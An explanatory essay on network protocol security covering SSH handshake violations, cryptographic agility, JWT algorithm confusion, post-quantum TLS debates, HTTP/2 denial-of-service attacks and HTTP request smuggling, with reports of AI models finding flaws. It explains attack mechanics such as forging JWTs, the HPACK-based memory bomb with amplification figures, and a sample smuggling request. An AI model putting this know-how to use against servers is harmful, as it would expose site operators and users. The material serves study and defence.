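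Some servers that announce the repair implement it incorrectly. In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested ten SSH servers by inserting forbidden messages at every point in the handshake, and seven broke the rules. Some developers had blocked a list of known messages but missed others, and some had enforced the rules for only some types of key exchange. Ordinary testing does not reveal these mistakes because a correct client never sends the forbidden messages. Most of the violations posed no immediate threat, but the tests also exposed a flaw in the SSH server of Erlang, a platform common in network equipment. Anyone who could reach that server could run programs on it without logging in.

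## Should a protocol let its users choose among algorithms?

A protocol with one fixed set of algorithms leaves no weaker option for a downgrade attack such as Logjam. But if somebody breaks one of those algorithms, every conforming implementation becomes unsafe at once, which makes the weakness a required flaw. Cryptographic agility, the ability to change a protocol's algorithms without replacing the protocol, can turn the required flaw into a permitted one, because a careful implementer can switch to another algorithm and still interoperate.

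### The case for agility

In *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696), Housley (2015) advises designers to assume that every algorithm will eventually become obsolete, because attacks improve and computers get faster. The guidelines, which are the IETF's agreed advice, require a protocol to identify the algorithms in use and to name at least one strong set that every implementation supports. Housley recommends keeping the mandatory set small and listing it in a separate document, which the IETF can update without changing the protocol. Ideally there are two sets, so that a replacement is already widely installed when the first fails. They should differ enough that one mathematical advance does not break both.

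WEP, the original encryption method for Wi-Fi, had no such replacement. Its designers built many details of the protocol around a single algorithm. When researchers found that WEP was weak, those details made an already large repair harder.

Moving to a new algorithm can be slow even when a protocol lets users choose among several. SHA-1 computes short fingerprints of data, which digital signatures rely on. Its successor, SHA-256, took more than five years to go from specification to widespread use, although the specifications and code were ready fairly promptly. Many vendors added SHA-256 only in their next major release, which administrators then had to install and configure. Owners of consumer devices often could not find an update, and infrastructure providers waited until all their potential clients could use the new algorithm. Products and the people running them caused most of the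 delay, so a well-designed message format could not have prevented it.

Agility also would not have fixed most of the flaws in the earlier sections. Housley acknowledges that an attack usually exploits the way a protocol uses an algorithm, while the algorithm itself remains strong. For example, changing the cipher would not have stopped the triple handshake attack or KRACK.

### WireGuard's fixed design

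WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, offers no choice of algorithms. It uses Curve25519 (a form of Diffie–Hellman based on elliptic curves) to exchange keys, ChaCha20 and Poly1305 to encrypt data and detect tampering, and BLAKE2s to calculate fingerprints. Its designer argued in *WireGuard* (Donenfeld, 2017) that the continuing series of TLS vulnerabilities showed how much complexity a choice of ciphers adds. WireGuard's Linux implementation has fewer than 4,000 lines of code, which makes it easier to review. But every endpoint must update if someone finds a flaw in one of the algorithms.

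James Bottomley objected to this in 2018, when Donenfeld proposed adding WireGuard to the Linux kernel. Bottomley wrote that if an algorithm failed, developers would have to either cut off everyone with the old version or rush to add support for a second version, and rushing leads to mistakes. He wanted WireGuard to handle two versions from the start, so that developers could test the change in advance.

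Donenfeld (2018) replied on the kernel mailing list that the protocol already had room for new versions. Every message begins with a type number, so a new version can use new numbers and run alongside the old one. Both ends also feed a string containing "v1" and the algorithms' names into their first calculations. If they disagree about the version or the algorithms, their results differ and the handshake fails. Donenfeld explained how developers could add a second version but did not provide the test version Bottomley had asked for.

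### When the message chooses the algorithm

JSON Web Tokens show how a choice of algorithms can create errors even if each algorithm is sound. A website typically issues a token when a user logs in, and the user's browser returns it with later requests. The token contains a header, a payload (such as the user's name) and a signature. The header's "alg" field names the signature algorithm.

In 2015 Tim McLean discovered that several widely used libraries trusted this field, as Spilman (2015) explained in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries*. A website would call a function such as verify(token, key), and the library would let the token decide how to check itself. An attacker could exploit this in two ways:

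- **No signature.** The attacker changes the user name in the payload, sets "alg" to "none" and removes the signature. The library accepts the token even though the website supplied a key.
- **The wrong kind of key.** With the algorithm RS256, the website signs tokens with a private key and checks them with a public one. With HS256, a single secret key does both. The attacker signs a forged token with HS256, using the website's public key as the secret, and sets "alg" to "HS256". The website calls verify(token, public key) as usual. The library treats the public key as an HS256 secret and finds that the signature matches.

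Tervoort (2023) points out in *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens* that the two kinds of algorithm are very different, since anyone who can check an HS256 token can also create one. Threatpost reported that the maintainer of the Python library fixed the confusion by letting a website list the algorithms it accepts. But the mistake has persisted. PentesterLab's *Another JWT Algorithm Confusion Vulnerability* describes it in cjwt, a C library, where it received a vulnerability number in 2024.

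This was a shared implementation error, since a library can ignore the attacker's choice and still accept every valid token. But the token format made the error easy to make by putting the choice of algorithm in a message that an attacker can write. Housley mentions a way to avoid the problem, which is for each end to store the algorithm's name next to the key. A key meant for RS256 then never works with HS256.

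### If the only permitted cipher broke tomorrow

Imagine a company with one server and 1,000 laptops. The server permits a single cipher, and tomorrow somebody publishes a program that breaks it. Attackers can now read any traffic they recorded earlier, whichever kind of protocol the company uses. Its exposure from then on depends on the design and on what the laptops already have installed:

| | Agile protocol, laptops have a second cipher | Agile protocol, laptops lack a second cipher | Fixed design |
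|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The server's administrator, who changes a setting | Software makers, then the owners of both ends | Protocol designers, then software makers, then the owners of both ends |
| How long do old and new coexist? | They need not, because the server can refuse the old cipher at once | Until the last laptop updates or loses access | Until the last laptop updates or loses access |
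| What can an attacker read meanwhile? | New traffic until the setting changes | New traffic from laptops without the update | New traffic from laptops without the update |

An agile protocol makes switching ciphers much faster only if the second cipher is already installed and works. Housley warns that rarely used code can hide bugs, so operators would need to use the fallback regularly. Without an installed fallback, an agile protocol still saves the time needed to design a new version, but its users have to install the new cipher, the slow step that delayed SHA-256.

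While a server accepts both old and new algorithms, an attacker can try to force a connection to use the old ones, which is called a downgrade. An agile protocol must protect its negotiation against this. In a fixed design, a client must not retry with the old version after a failed connection. Browsers did so before the POODLE attack.

A fixed design is less risky for a private network than for the web. WireGuard devices must know each other's public keys before they connect, so the company running the network has a list of the machines to update and could refuse the old version from each machine once it has been updated. A public web server accepts connections from strangers, so its operator has no such list.

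### Fewer choices

Designers can limit the number of choices without abolishing them by naming whole suites of algorithms, as TLS 1.2 does. Experts can then check each combination in advance. If a protocol instead lists algorithms separately, three kinds of algorithm with four options each need only 12 names but allow 64 combinations, and each program must work out which of them to accept. However, the number of suites can grow quickly as designers add algorithms, and Housley considers either approach acceptable.

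With versioned replacement, as in WireGuard, each version of the protocol has one suite of algorithms, and a new version replaces the whole suite. Housley accepts that this makes a protocol simpler and saves administrators from choosing algorithms, and Donenfeld accepts that the algorithms may need replacing. They differ mainly on whether users should have the replacement installed before they need it. The scenario above supports Housley's view that they should, provided that the protocol offers very few options and protects the negotiation.

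### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A powerful enough quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, including Curve25519. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when such a machine exists, so protocols need new key exchanges before then. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised ML-KEM, which relies on a different mathematical problem. In ML-KEM, the client sends a public key and the server uses it to encrypt a shared secret, which the client decrypts.

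NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) extends agility beyond protocols to applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure. Its definition also includes keeping systems running while algorithms are changed. NIST noted on publication that the post-quantum transition had revealed significant difficulties in adapting applications. The broader definition fits the experience with SHA-1, where the specifications were ready years before the products.

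TLS 1.3 already let clients and servers negotiate a key exchange, so its designers could add ML-KEM as a new option. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, August 2026) standardised a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which runs Curve25519 and ML-KEM in the same handshake. The connection's keys are derived from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. The paper calls this hybrid "widely deployed" but gives no percentage.

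A hybrid uses algorithms together so that an attacker must break all of them, whereas a list of options lets users choose one. Suppose two algorithms each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing over some period. If a protocol accepts either one and an attacker can force the choice, the protocol is exposed when at least one fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. A hybrid is exposed only when both fail, and the chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The assumption of independence needs the same caution here as in N-version programming. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if both algorithms draw on the same insecure random number generator, a leak through one also weakens the other.

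The IETF's TLS working group has argued since 2025 over whether to publish a second option that uses ML-KEM alone. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies this "pure" version. An earlier draft by Connolly gave four reasons for it: smaller keys, less computation, simplicity and regulations that require it. At the same strength, the client sends 1,184 bytes, only slightly fewer than the hybrid's 1,216. Regulation is a stronger reason, because some buyers may have no choice.

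Opponents included Nadim Kobeissi, who had analysed TLS 1.3, the cryptographer Tanja Lange, and Daniel Bernstein, whose idea of random ports had helped to repair DNS. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that none of them claimed ML-KEM was broken. They worried that if someone found a weakness, attackers could decrypt every pure session they had recorded, whereas Curve25519 would still protect hybrid sessions from anyone without a quantum computer. Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, also prefers the hybrid until a quantum computer can fully break the older algorithm, after which that algorithm would add no protection.

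Viktor Dukhovni defended publication, arguing that people who choose pure ML-KEM need a stable specification for it (Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*). The TLS working group's chairs found no consensus after the first call for comments in late 2025. In July 2026, after the third call, they declared rough consensus for publication, estimating support among established participants and experts at "roughly 7/10". They declined to explain how they weighed the responses.

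By October 2026 the pure version was awaiting publication as an informational document. The IETF's registry marks the hybrid as recommended and the pure version as "N", meaning that the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. There is a strong case for making the hybrid the default, because it guards against an undiscovered weakness in ML-KEM while adding only 32 bytes in each direction and some computation. Anyone who keeps using the hybrid will still have that protection after the pure version is published, but Lange worried that readers would take any RFC as an endorsement.

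Old algorithms also remain a risk during the transition. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for migrating corporate networks, warns that connections can be downgraded to traditional key exchange while both ends still support it.

The change has been harder for WireGuard. Each of its handshake messages must fit in one packet of roughly 1,200 bytes (Hashimoto, Katsumata and colleagues, *Revisiting PQ WireGuard*, 2025). The first message takes 148 bytes, so adding an ML-KEM-768 key would bring it to 1,332. The smaller ML-KEM-512 key would fit, and *Adding message type 5/6 for PQC*, a proposal on WireGuard's mailing list, combines it with another algorithm for long-term keys. But in March 2026, the kernel developer Eric Biggers wrote in *Kernel ML-KEM implementation plans* that the first step was still to work out a plan with WireGuard's developers. The difficulty comes partly from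 a message format that suits small elliptic-curve keys, much as WEP's format suited its one cipher.

WireGuard users have a temporary solution. Since 2017 the protocol has let both ends add a secret key exchanged beforehand, an option Donenfeld included as a precaution against quantum computers. *Post-Quantum WireGuard* describes how to deliver such keys over connections protected by ML-KEM, without changing WireGuard.

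### Algorithms broken by AI

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. One recovers keys in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. The other is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a deployed algorithm, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* states that no production software has to change. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the HAWK attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme being standardised, because Falcon relies on a different mathematical problem.

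Thomas Espitau, a cryptographer who has published research on HAWK, told Live Science that candidates exist "to be attacked before they are deployed, not after" (*AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, and people mostly managed the project and checked the results.

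Housley wrote in 2015 that algorithms rarely fail without warning, which gives designers of fixed protocols time to prepare a new version. That time could shrink if cryptanalysis takes less effort. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expects AI models to eventually examine widely used algorithms, and that it has not settled how researchers, companies and governments should respond if a model finds a flaw.

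## Is the HTTP/2 specification to blame when its features exhaust servers?

Attackers can overload a server using a protocol's ordinary features, as KeyTrap did with DNS resolvers. Since 2023, three notable denial-of-service attacks have exploited features of HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol for web requests, in this way: Rapid Reset, MadeYouReset and the HTTP/2 Bomb. Each affected servers from several makers. Servers could have resisted all three attacks while conforming to the standard, but many failed to, and engineers disagree about whether to blame the standard or the server software.

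### What the features are for

Under the older HTTP/1.1, a connection carries whole messages one after another, so browsers load pages faster by opening as many as six connections to a site. HTTP/2 cuts messages into labelled pieces, which lets many requests share one connection. Each request and its response form a stream, and the server can answer the streams in any order.

A server limits its workload by announcing how many streams a client may have open at once. The standard recommends allowing at least 100. Either end can cancel a stream by sending a reset, so a browser can stop loading an image the user has scrolled past while keeping the connection open for everything else.

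Requests also contain headers, such as cookies and a description of the browser, which barely change from one request to the next. A compression method called HPACK keeps recent headers in a table at both ends, so the client can replace a header it has sent before with a reference, usually a single byte. In a test described in Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023), the message that opened the first request took 26 bytes and each later one took 9.

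Flow control stops a fast server from overwhelming a slow phone. The client announces how many bytes of a response it is ready to receive. Once the server has sent that many, it must wait for permission to send more.

### Rapid Reset

The stream limit applies only to open streams. As soon as a client resets a stream, it counts as closed and the client may open another. Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* gives the example of a connection with a limit of 100. The client makes 100 expensive requests, cancels them all, makes 100 more, and so on. Messages arrive in the order the client sent them, so the old streams always close before the new ones open, and the client never exceeds the limit.

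If each response takes a tenth of a second, a limit of 100 streams holds an ordinary client to about 1,000 requests a second on each connection, because it has to wait for responses. A client that cancels its requests does not have to wait, so only its bandwidth limits it. In Cloudflare's test, one network packet carried 525 requests to a server with a limit of 100, and the server detected no violation.

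This would do little harm if servers could drop cancelled work immediately. But on many sites, a proxy passes requests to other machines, which may keep working on a request after the proxy has closed its stream.

From late August 2023, attackers used this method against some of the largest Internet companies. Kiner and April (2023), in *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*, reported a peak of 398 million requests a second, nearly nine times Google's record from the year before. Cloudflare measured a peak of 201 million and Amazon Web Services 155 million. The attack on Cloudflare came from only about 20,000 machines, each sending roughly 10,000 requests a second. Cloudflare estimated that the whole web normally handles one to three billion requests a second, so the attack on Google at its peak equalled 13 to 40 per cent of that.

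The companies absorbed most of this. At Cloudflare, about 1 per cent of requests failed during the first wave, rising to around 12 per cent for a few seconds. The three companies warned other makers privately and announced the method together on 10 October.

Cloudflare's main fix was to monitor the resets from each client and close connections that abused them. It also lowered its stream limit to 64, but many browsers assume a limit of 100 and start sending requests before they learn the real one. When a page such as an image gallery made a browser send 100 requests at once, Cloudflare's servers reset the 36 excess streams, treated those resets as a sign of abuse and closed the connection. The page then failed to load, so Cloudflare raised the limit to 100.

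### MadeYouReset

Some vendors had fixed Rapid Reset by counting only the resets that clients sent. In August 2025, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University showed that a client could avoid this count by making the server send the resets. The standard requires a server to reset a stream after certain errors, such as when more data arrives after the end of a request. The client sends a valid request and then deliberately makes such an error. The server resets the stream and stops counting it as open, but the backend may still be preparing the response.

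Thomson and Pardue (2023), in *Using HTTP/3 Stream Limits in HTTP/2*, had pointed out this possibility a month after the announcement of Rapid Reset. Martin Thomson is an editor of the HTTP/2 standard, and Lucas Pardue has written about both attacks for Cloudflare.

Servers that limited the work itself were safe, according to their makers' statements to the CERT Coordination Center. The web server built into the Go programming language caps how many requests it handles at once, so it doesn't matter which end cancels a stream. The lighttpd server closes its connection to the program doing the work. The Envoy proxy's defences against Rapid Reset also stopped the new attack.

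The affected programs included Apache Tomcat, Netty and Varnish. CERT/CC lists 12 organisations as affected, but some, such as Mozilla, only ran or distributed other makers' software. When Akamai published its account, nobody had observed a live attack.

### The HTTP/2 Bomb

In *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*, Luong, Phan and Lam (2026) of the security company Calif described an attack on five widely used programs in their default settings: nginx, Apache httpd, Microsoft IIS, Envoy and Cloudflare's Pingora. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, read the programs' code and combined two techniques that had been public for a decade. The triple handshake attack on TLS similarly combined resumption with renegotiation.

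One of these techniques is the compression bomb. A client places a header in the HPACK table once and then refers to it thousands of times. Each reference takes the client one byte to send, but the server creates a new copy of the header. Cory Benfield, who later co-edited the revised HTTP/2 standard, named this the "HPACK Bomb" in 2016. At the time, the attack relied on large headers, so servers began limiting the total size of the headers after decompression. The new version can stay under that limit by using an almost empty header. It instead fills memory with the records that the server creates to track each header, which take about 70 bytes each in nginx, IIS and Pingora.

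Apache and Envoy limited the number of headers in a request, but HTTP/2 lets a client split its cookies across several headers, and neither program counted these pieces towards the limit. Apache also rebuilt the combined cookie whenever another piece arrived and kept all the earlier copies. If each piece adds one unit of length, n pieces leave copies with a total length of 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. Its memory use therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces.

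The other technique uses flow control to stop the server from freeing the memory. The client withholds permission to send the response, so the server cannot finish the request. If a client sends r bytes a second, each byte occupies A bytes of the server's memory, and the server keeps that memory for T seconds, the amount in use levels off at:

M = r × A × T

Suppose a client sends one megabyte a second to a server with an amplification of 70. If each request lasts a tenth of a second, the server holds 7 megabytes in memory. If the client can stretch each request to a minute, the server holds 4.2 gigabytes. Luong and colleagues argue that HPACK's designers considered the amplification but overlooked how long requests can last.

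The table gives their results for four of the programs. The last column is the memory divided by the amplification, which estimates how much data the attacker had to send.

| Server | Amplification | Memory filled | Data sent by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy 1.37.2 | Up to about 5,700:1 | 32 GB in 10 seconds | 6 to 8 MB |
| Apache httpd 2.4.67 | About 4,000:1 | 32 GB in 18 seconds | 8 MB |
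| nginx 1.29.7 | About 70:1 | 32 GB in 45 seconds | 460 MB |
| IIS on Windows Server 2025 | About 68:1 | 64 GB in 45 seconds | 940 MB |

Envoy's figure is a range because the amplification was lower, about 3,800:1, when the attack used several streams. According to Luong and colleagues, a home computer with a 100-megabit connection can make a vulnerable server inaccessible within seconds. The figures for Envoy and Apache support this. The attack on nginx would use most of such a connection for 45 seconds, and the attack on IIS would need about 170 megabits a second, although a server with less memory would fail sooner.

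A search found more than 880,000 websites that supported HTTP/2 and ran one of the five programs. Many of these sites sit behind a content delivery network, a large group of shared servers that is much harder to overload.

HPACK was a response to CRIME, a 2012 attack that recovered cookies from compressed headers. A member of the Calif team helped discover CRIME and then reviewed HPACK for Google. In an epilogue to the article, the reviewer admits to concentrating on CRIME and never considering a bomb.

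Some programs were not vulnerable to the HTTP/2 Bomb attack. Varnish Software's *A note on how Varnish handles the HTTP/2 Bomb Announcement* (2026) explains that Varnish decompresses headers in a fixed-size buffer, limits their number and by default lets a stream wait only five seconds for permission to send. HAProxy, which makes the proxy of the same name, also attributes its proxy's resistance to fixed memory limits for each connection and stream.

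### How one patch exposed other servers

The DNS vendors released their patches together in 2008, but Luong and colleagues approached software makers one at a time. They told nginx's developers in April 2026, and a public fix followed the next day. They told Apache on 27 May, and a developer fixed the flaw in public code that same day.

Anyone who compared the old code with the new could see what the developers had fixed. Luong and colleagues used these changes to find that IIS, Envoy and Pingora were vulnerable too, and they warned that any capable AI model could turn the changes into a working attack. They notified the makers of all three and published their article on 2 June, before any of them had a patch.

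| Program | First fix in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| nginx | April | A default limit of 1,000 headers per request |
| Apache httpd | 27 May | Pieces of cookies count towards the header limit |
| Envoy | 3–4 June | Cookies count towards limits on the size and number of headers |
| Pingora | 4 June | Default limits on HTTP/2 resources |
| IIS | 9 June | New protections and a setting that limits the number of headers |

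Envoy's advisory, reproduced in Coopersmith's (2026) security mailing list post *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora*, traces the problem to two faults. Envoy checked the size of a request's headers without fully counting the cookies, and its HTTP/2 library limited the compressed size but not the decompressed size. A complete repair had to correct both. Envoy's release notes, *1.36.7 (June 4, 2026)* (2026), describe the new limits.

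The hurried fix affected some legitimate traffic. *Followup emergency release for CVE-2026-47774* (Nezdolii, 2026) told Envoy's users that the fix could disrupt sites with very large cookies or many separate ones. On 15 June, *Envoy follow-up releases for CVE-2026-47774 mitigation* (Nezdolii, 2026) announced further versions with more controls for operators.

Cloudflare released its fix in *Pingora 0.8.1* (2026). Microsoft's *CVE-2026-49160 HTTP.sys Denial of Service Vulnerability* credits Quang Luong "in collaboration with Codex" for the IIS flaw. When Microsoft released its patch, Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) listed the flaw as publicly known but not exploited.

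The search for vulnerable programs continued after the article appeared. The developers of H2O, another web server, added limits on 3 June. On 6 June, Rothenberg (2026), in *CVE-2026-10725*, reported that an HTTP/2 library for Perl was vulnerable. Buer (2026), of Varnish Software, remarked that Calif had contacted the company before but had not notified it this time.

There was a good case for publishing the article once the fixes for nginx and Apache were public, because the fixes gave attackers a clue to the flaw and most operators would otherwise have had no warning. Operators could protect themselves by switching off HTTP/2, which Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-007 HTTP/2 HPACK Denial of Service* (2026) recommended as a temporary measure. Browsers then fall back to HTTP/1.1, which loads pages more slowly.

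But Calif's decision to notify one maker at a time helped create this dilemma. The attack relied on features that every HTTP/2 server has to handle, so the researchers had good reason to test other programs before nginx's fix revealed the problem. Envoy's advisory credits a different finder, Ryoga Yamashita, which suggests that the flaw would not have stayed secret for long anyway.

### The specification or the programs?

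In 2023 Cloudflare attributed Rapid Reset to "an underlying weakness in the HTTP/2 protocol". The official vulnerability record, quoted in TechTarget's *'Rapid Reset' DDoS attacks exploiting HTTP/2 vulnerability*, also named the protocol as the cause. Two years later, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-8671* called MadeYouReset "not a protocol bug", and the IETF's HTTP working group told CERT/CC that it was an implementation issue.

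Luong and colleagues blame the standard for the Bomb. The remedy in the HPACK specification's section on memory exhaustion is to limit the size of the table, but the Bomb works with a very small table. They argue that if five independent implementations have the same kind of bug despite that section, "the defect is in the spec".

All three attacks exploited permitted flaws. A server can limit the work it does for each client, the number of headers in a request and the time it waits for a stalled response, and still conform to the specification and work with ordinary browsers. MadeYouReset comes closest to exploiting a required flaw, because a server MUST reset the stream after certain errors. But the server doesn't have to keep working on the request after the reset, or exclude that work from its limits.

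Five similar failures do not prove that a specification is defective, because programmers working independently can make the same mistakes, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The five failures also differed. Apache and Envoy limited the number of headers but failed to count cookies, while nginx had no such limit and had to add one.

However, the working group's standard of judgement is too lenient. The group set out that standard in a response to another attack, described in CERT Coordination Center's *Denial-of-service vulnerability in HTTP/2 servers via stalled flow-control conditions* (2026). In that attack, the client requests many large files and refuses to accept them, so complete responses pile up in the server's memory. CERT/CC listed seven organisations as affected, including Citrix, F5 and Meta. The servers from Go, HAProxy and lighttpd were not affected, and neither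 was Fastly, because it had replaced an unlimited buffer with a small one.

The working group argued that a specification is good if a competent team can communicate securely by following it. The DNS standard would have passed this test in 2008 because a few careful teams had followed it safely, even though most resolvers were vulnerable. The test shows only that implementers can avoid a flaw while following the specification, and it doesn't measure how many of them will.

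The HTTP/2 standard recommends that implementations track the use of features that can overload them and set limits. In the Cloudflare article *MadeYouReset*, Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) credit this advice and the defences added after Rapid Reset with protecting most major implementations in 2025. Those defences probably mattered more, because the advice was already in the standard in 2023, when Cloudflare believed that every modern web server was vulnerable to Rapid Reset. Thomson and Pardue also note that the advice did not explicitly mention stream cancellation as a danger.

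A different design could have prevented most of the trouble with resets. In QUIC, the transport protocol beneath the newer HTTP/3, a client that has used all the streams it was granted needs the server's permission to open more. Cancelling a stream does not automatically grant the client another, so the server can finish or discard the old work before allowing more. Thomson and Pardue proposed adding this mechanism to HTTP/2, where they saw an exposure "for which a remedy is not supported in the protocol".

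Their mechanism was optional, so an attacker could leave it out, and a server that required it would have turned away existing browsers. In a message to the working group, Thomson (2023) did not claim that it would fix the problem. The proposal expired in May 2024 without becoming a standard.

The standard deserves less of the blame for the Bomb, since each maker could stop it by setting limits in its own program. Moving to HTTP/3 would not remove the need for such limits, and Microsoft's new setting covers both versions. But the Bomb shows that general advice to set limits leaves each team a lot to work out. Luong and colleagues recommend separate limits on the size and number of headers, with every piece of a cookie included in the count, and a maximum lifetime for stalled streams even if the client keeps sending small updates. In its July 2026 response, the working group maintained that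 implementers were responsible, but it accepted that unlimited buffering of stalled responses was common enough to mention in any future revision of the standard.

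## When do differences between implementations create the vulnerability?

In the cases so far, implementation diversity either protected some users or made little difference, but it can also cause harm when one message passes through several programs in turn. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same input differently, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it even if each program would be safe by itself.

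### One message with two lengths

Many websites put a front-end server between their visitors and the back-end server that produces the pages. The front end often sends different visitors' requests over one shared connection. In HTTP/1.1 these requests follow each other with no separator, so the back end has to work out where each request ends from the request itself.

A request can give its length in two ways. The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes in the body. The Transfer-Encoding header can announce that the body comes in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero at the end. *Request Smuggling*, a guide to testing web servers, has an example with both headers:

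```
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Content-Length: 13
Transfer-Encoding: chunked

0

SMUGGLED
```

Each line break counts as two bytes, so the body is 13 bytes long. A front end that uses Content-Length forwards all 13 as one request. A back end that uses Transfer-Encoding stops after the first five bytes, which are the zero and the blank line. It treats the other eight, SMUGGLED, as the start of the next request on the connection, and that request may come from another visitor.

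In a real attack, the leftover bytes form an unfinished request that the next visitor's request completes, as in the 2009 attack on TLS renegotiation.

| Front end uses | Back end uses | What happens to the last eight bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Content-Length | Content-Length | Both servers treat them as part of the first request |
| Transfer-Encoding | Transfer-Encoding | Both treat them as the start of the attacker's next request |
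| Content-Length | Transfer-Encoding | The back end joins them to another visitor's request |
| Transfer-Encoding | Content-Length | The back end waits for them, and the connection usually stalls |

### How the standard tried to settle the conflict

Amit Klein and three colleagues published a paper on request smuggling in 2005, listed in Y-Security's *Testing for HTTP Request Smuggling* (2026). The IETF's current standard, *HTTP/1.1* (RFC 9112; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), forbids a sender from using both the Transfer-Encoding and Content-Length headers in one message. If both arrive anyway, Transfer-Encoding overrides Content-Length, and a front end must delete Content-Length before forwarding the request. The server may also reject the request, and in either case it must close the connection after replying.

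The designers could have made it invalid to send both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding. They instead specified which header takes precedence, because some early programs sent both, with an estimated Content-Length for progress bars. Sending both is still dangerous if a server further along the chain supports only HTTP/1.0, which has no Transfer-Encoding.

Nottingham (2021) told the IETF's HTTP working group in July that researchers seemed to have found a smuggling vulnerability that could arise "even if the specification's requirements are followed closely". Nottingham asked whether to strengthen the advice that servers "ought to" treat a message with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers as an error. The standard published in June 2022 kept "ought to".

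An order of precedence also fails if one server does not recognise the overriding header. If an attacker writes "Transfer-Encoding : chunked", with a space before the colon, a lenient server ignores the space and uses Transfer-Encoding, while another does not recognise the name and uses Content-Length. RFC 9112 requires servers to reject such requests, because differences in handling the space had already caused vulnerabilities. The standard still allows some variation elsewhere, so *Request Smuggling* leaves several of its tests unscored.

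### The case for abandoning HTTP/1.1 between servers

James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, had been finding these attacks since 2019. In his 2025 paper *HTTP/1.1 must die*, he argued that patching individual programs would never end them.

Kettle's new tool tested directly for differences in how servers read headers. It sent a website a normal header, a slightly malformed copy and some control requests, then compared the responses. If only the malformed copy produced a certain response, one server in the chain had probably recognised the header while another had missed it.

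The researcher Wannes Verwimp found an attack that redirected visitors from websites it had not targeted. The fault was inside Cloudflare's network and exposed more than 24 million sites. Cloudflare's *Resolving a request smuggling vulnerability in Pingora* explains that the company's proxy normally read or discarded the whole body of a request before reusing a connection. The proxy skipped this step when it answered from its cache, so the unread body became the start of the next request. Cloudflare disabled the component within 22 hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

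Kettle also found a way to exploit the stalled connections in the last row of the table. A similar stall, which many researchers had thought harmless, occurs if the front end overlooks Content-Length and assumes an empty body, while the back end waits for the number of bytes the header specifies. Windows reserves certain file names, such as "con", and a request for one made Microsoft's IIS server reply without waiting for the body. IIS then took the missing bytes from the beginning of the next request. Kettle used two carefully measured requests to turn this into an attack on other visitors.

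Working with three bug hunters, Kettle found more flaws in how servers handle Expect, a header that a client uses to ask permission before sending the body of a request. Even a valid Expect header confused some servers. (Uneven support for optional features also causes trouble in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools.) At Akamai, a malformed Expect header earned the bug hunters 74 rewards totaling $221,000. Akamai's *CVE-2025-32094* (2025) traces the problem to two defects that made two of its servers read the same request differently. Akamai describes its fix as quick, but Kettle says the full repair took 65 days.

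Kettle accepts that all these attacks exploited implementation flaws, but argues that HTTP/1.1's weak boundaries between requests let tiny mistakes expose whole websites. Kettle wants front ends to use HTTP/2 when they contact back ends, because it gives each message one built-in length, but sees little need to change the connection from the browser, which different visitors rarely share. Translating HTTP/2 into HTTP/1.1 at the front end makes matters worse, because it adds another statement of the message's length. Kettle also acknowledges that HTTP/2 is more complex and has had denial-of-service flaws such as Rapid Reset.

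In *What about http 1 must die?*, a reply on the Squid proxy's mailing list, Amos Jeffries (2025) called the paper a list of theoretical flaws that might occur if a program is badly designed, and pointed out that following the standard prevents several of them. Jeffries did not yet think that HTTP/1.1 "must die", but agreed that the time to stop using it for communication was approaching.

Other vendors responded in different ways:

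- Amazon Web Services knew that its load balancer and IIS could disagree about malformed headers, according to Kettle. It left the default unchanged so that very old clients could still connect, but customers can choose stricter settings.
- F5's *HTTP/1.1’s Limitations* offers attack signatures, patterns by which a firewall recognises and blocks known attacks. Kettle considers such filters easy to bypass.
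- NGINX had no HTTP/2 support for back ends when Smaldone, in *HTTP/2 support for reverse-proxy*, asked about it after reading Kettle's paper. The first replies found no plans, but another user then pointed to a draft.

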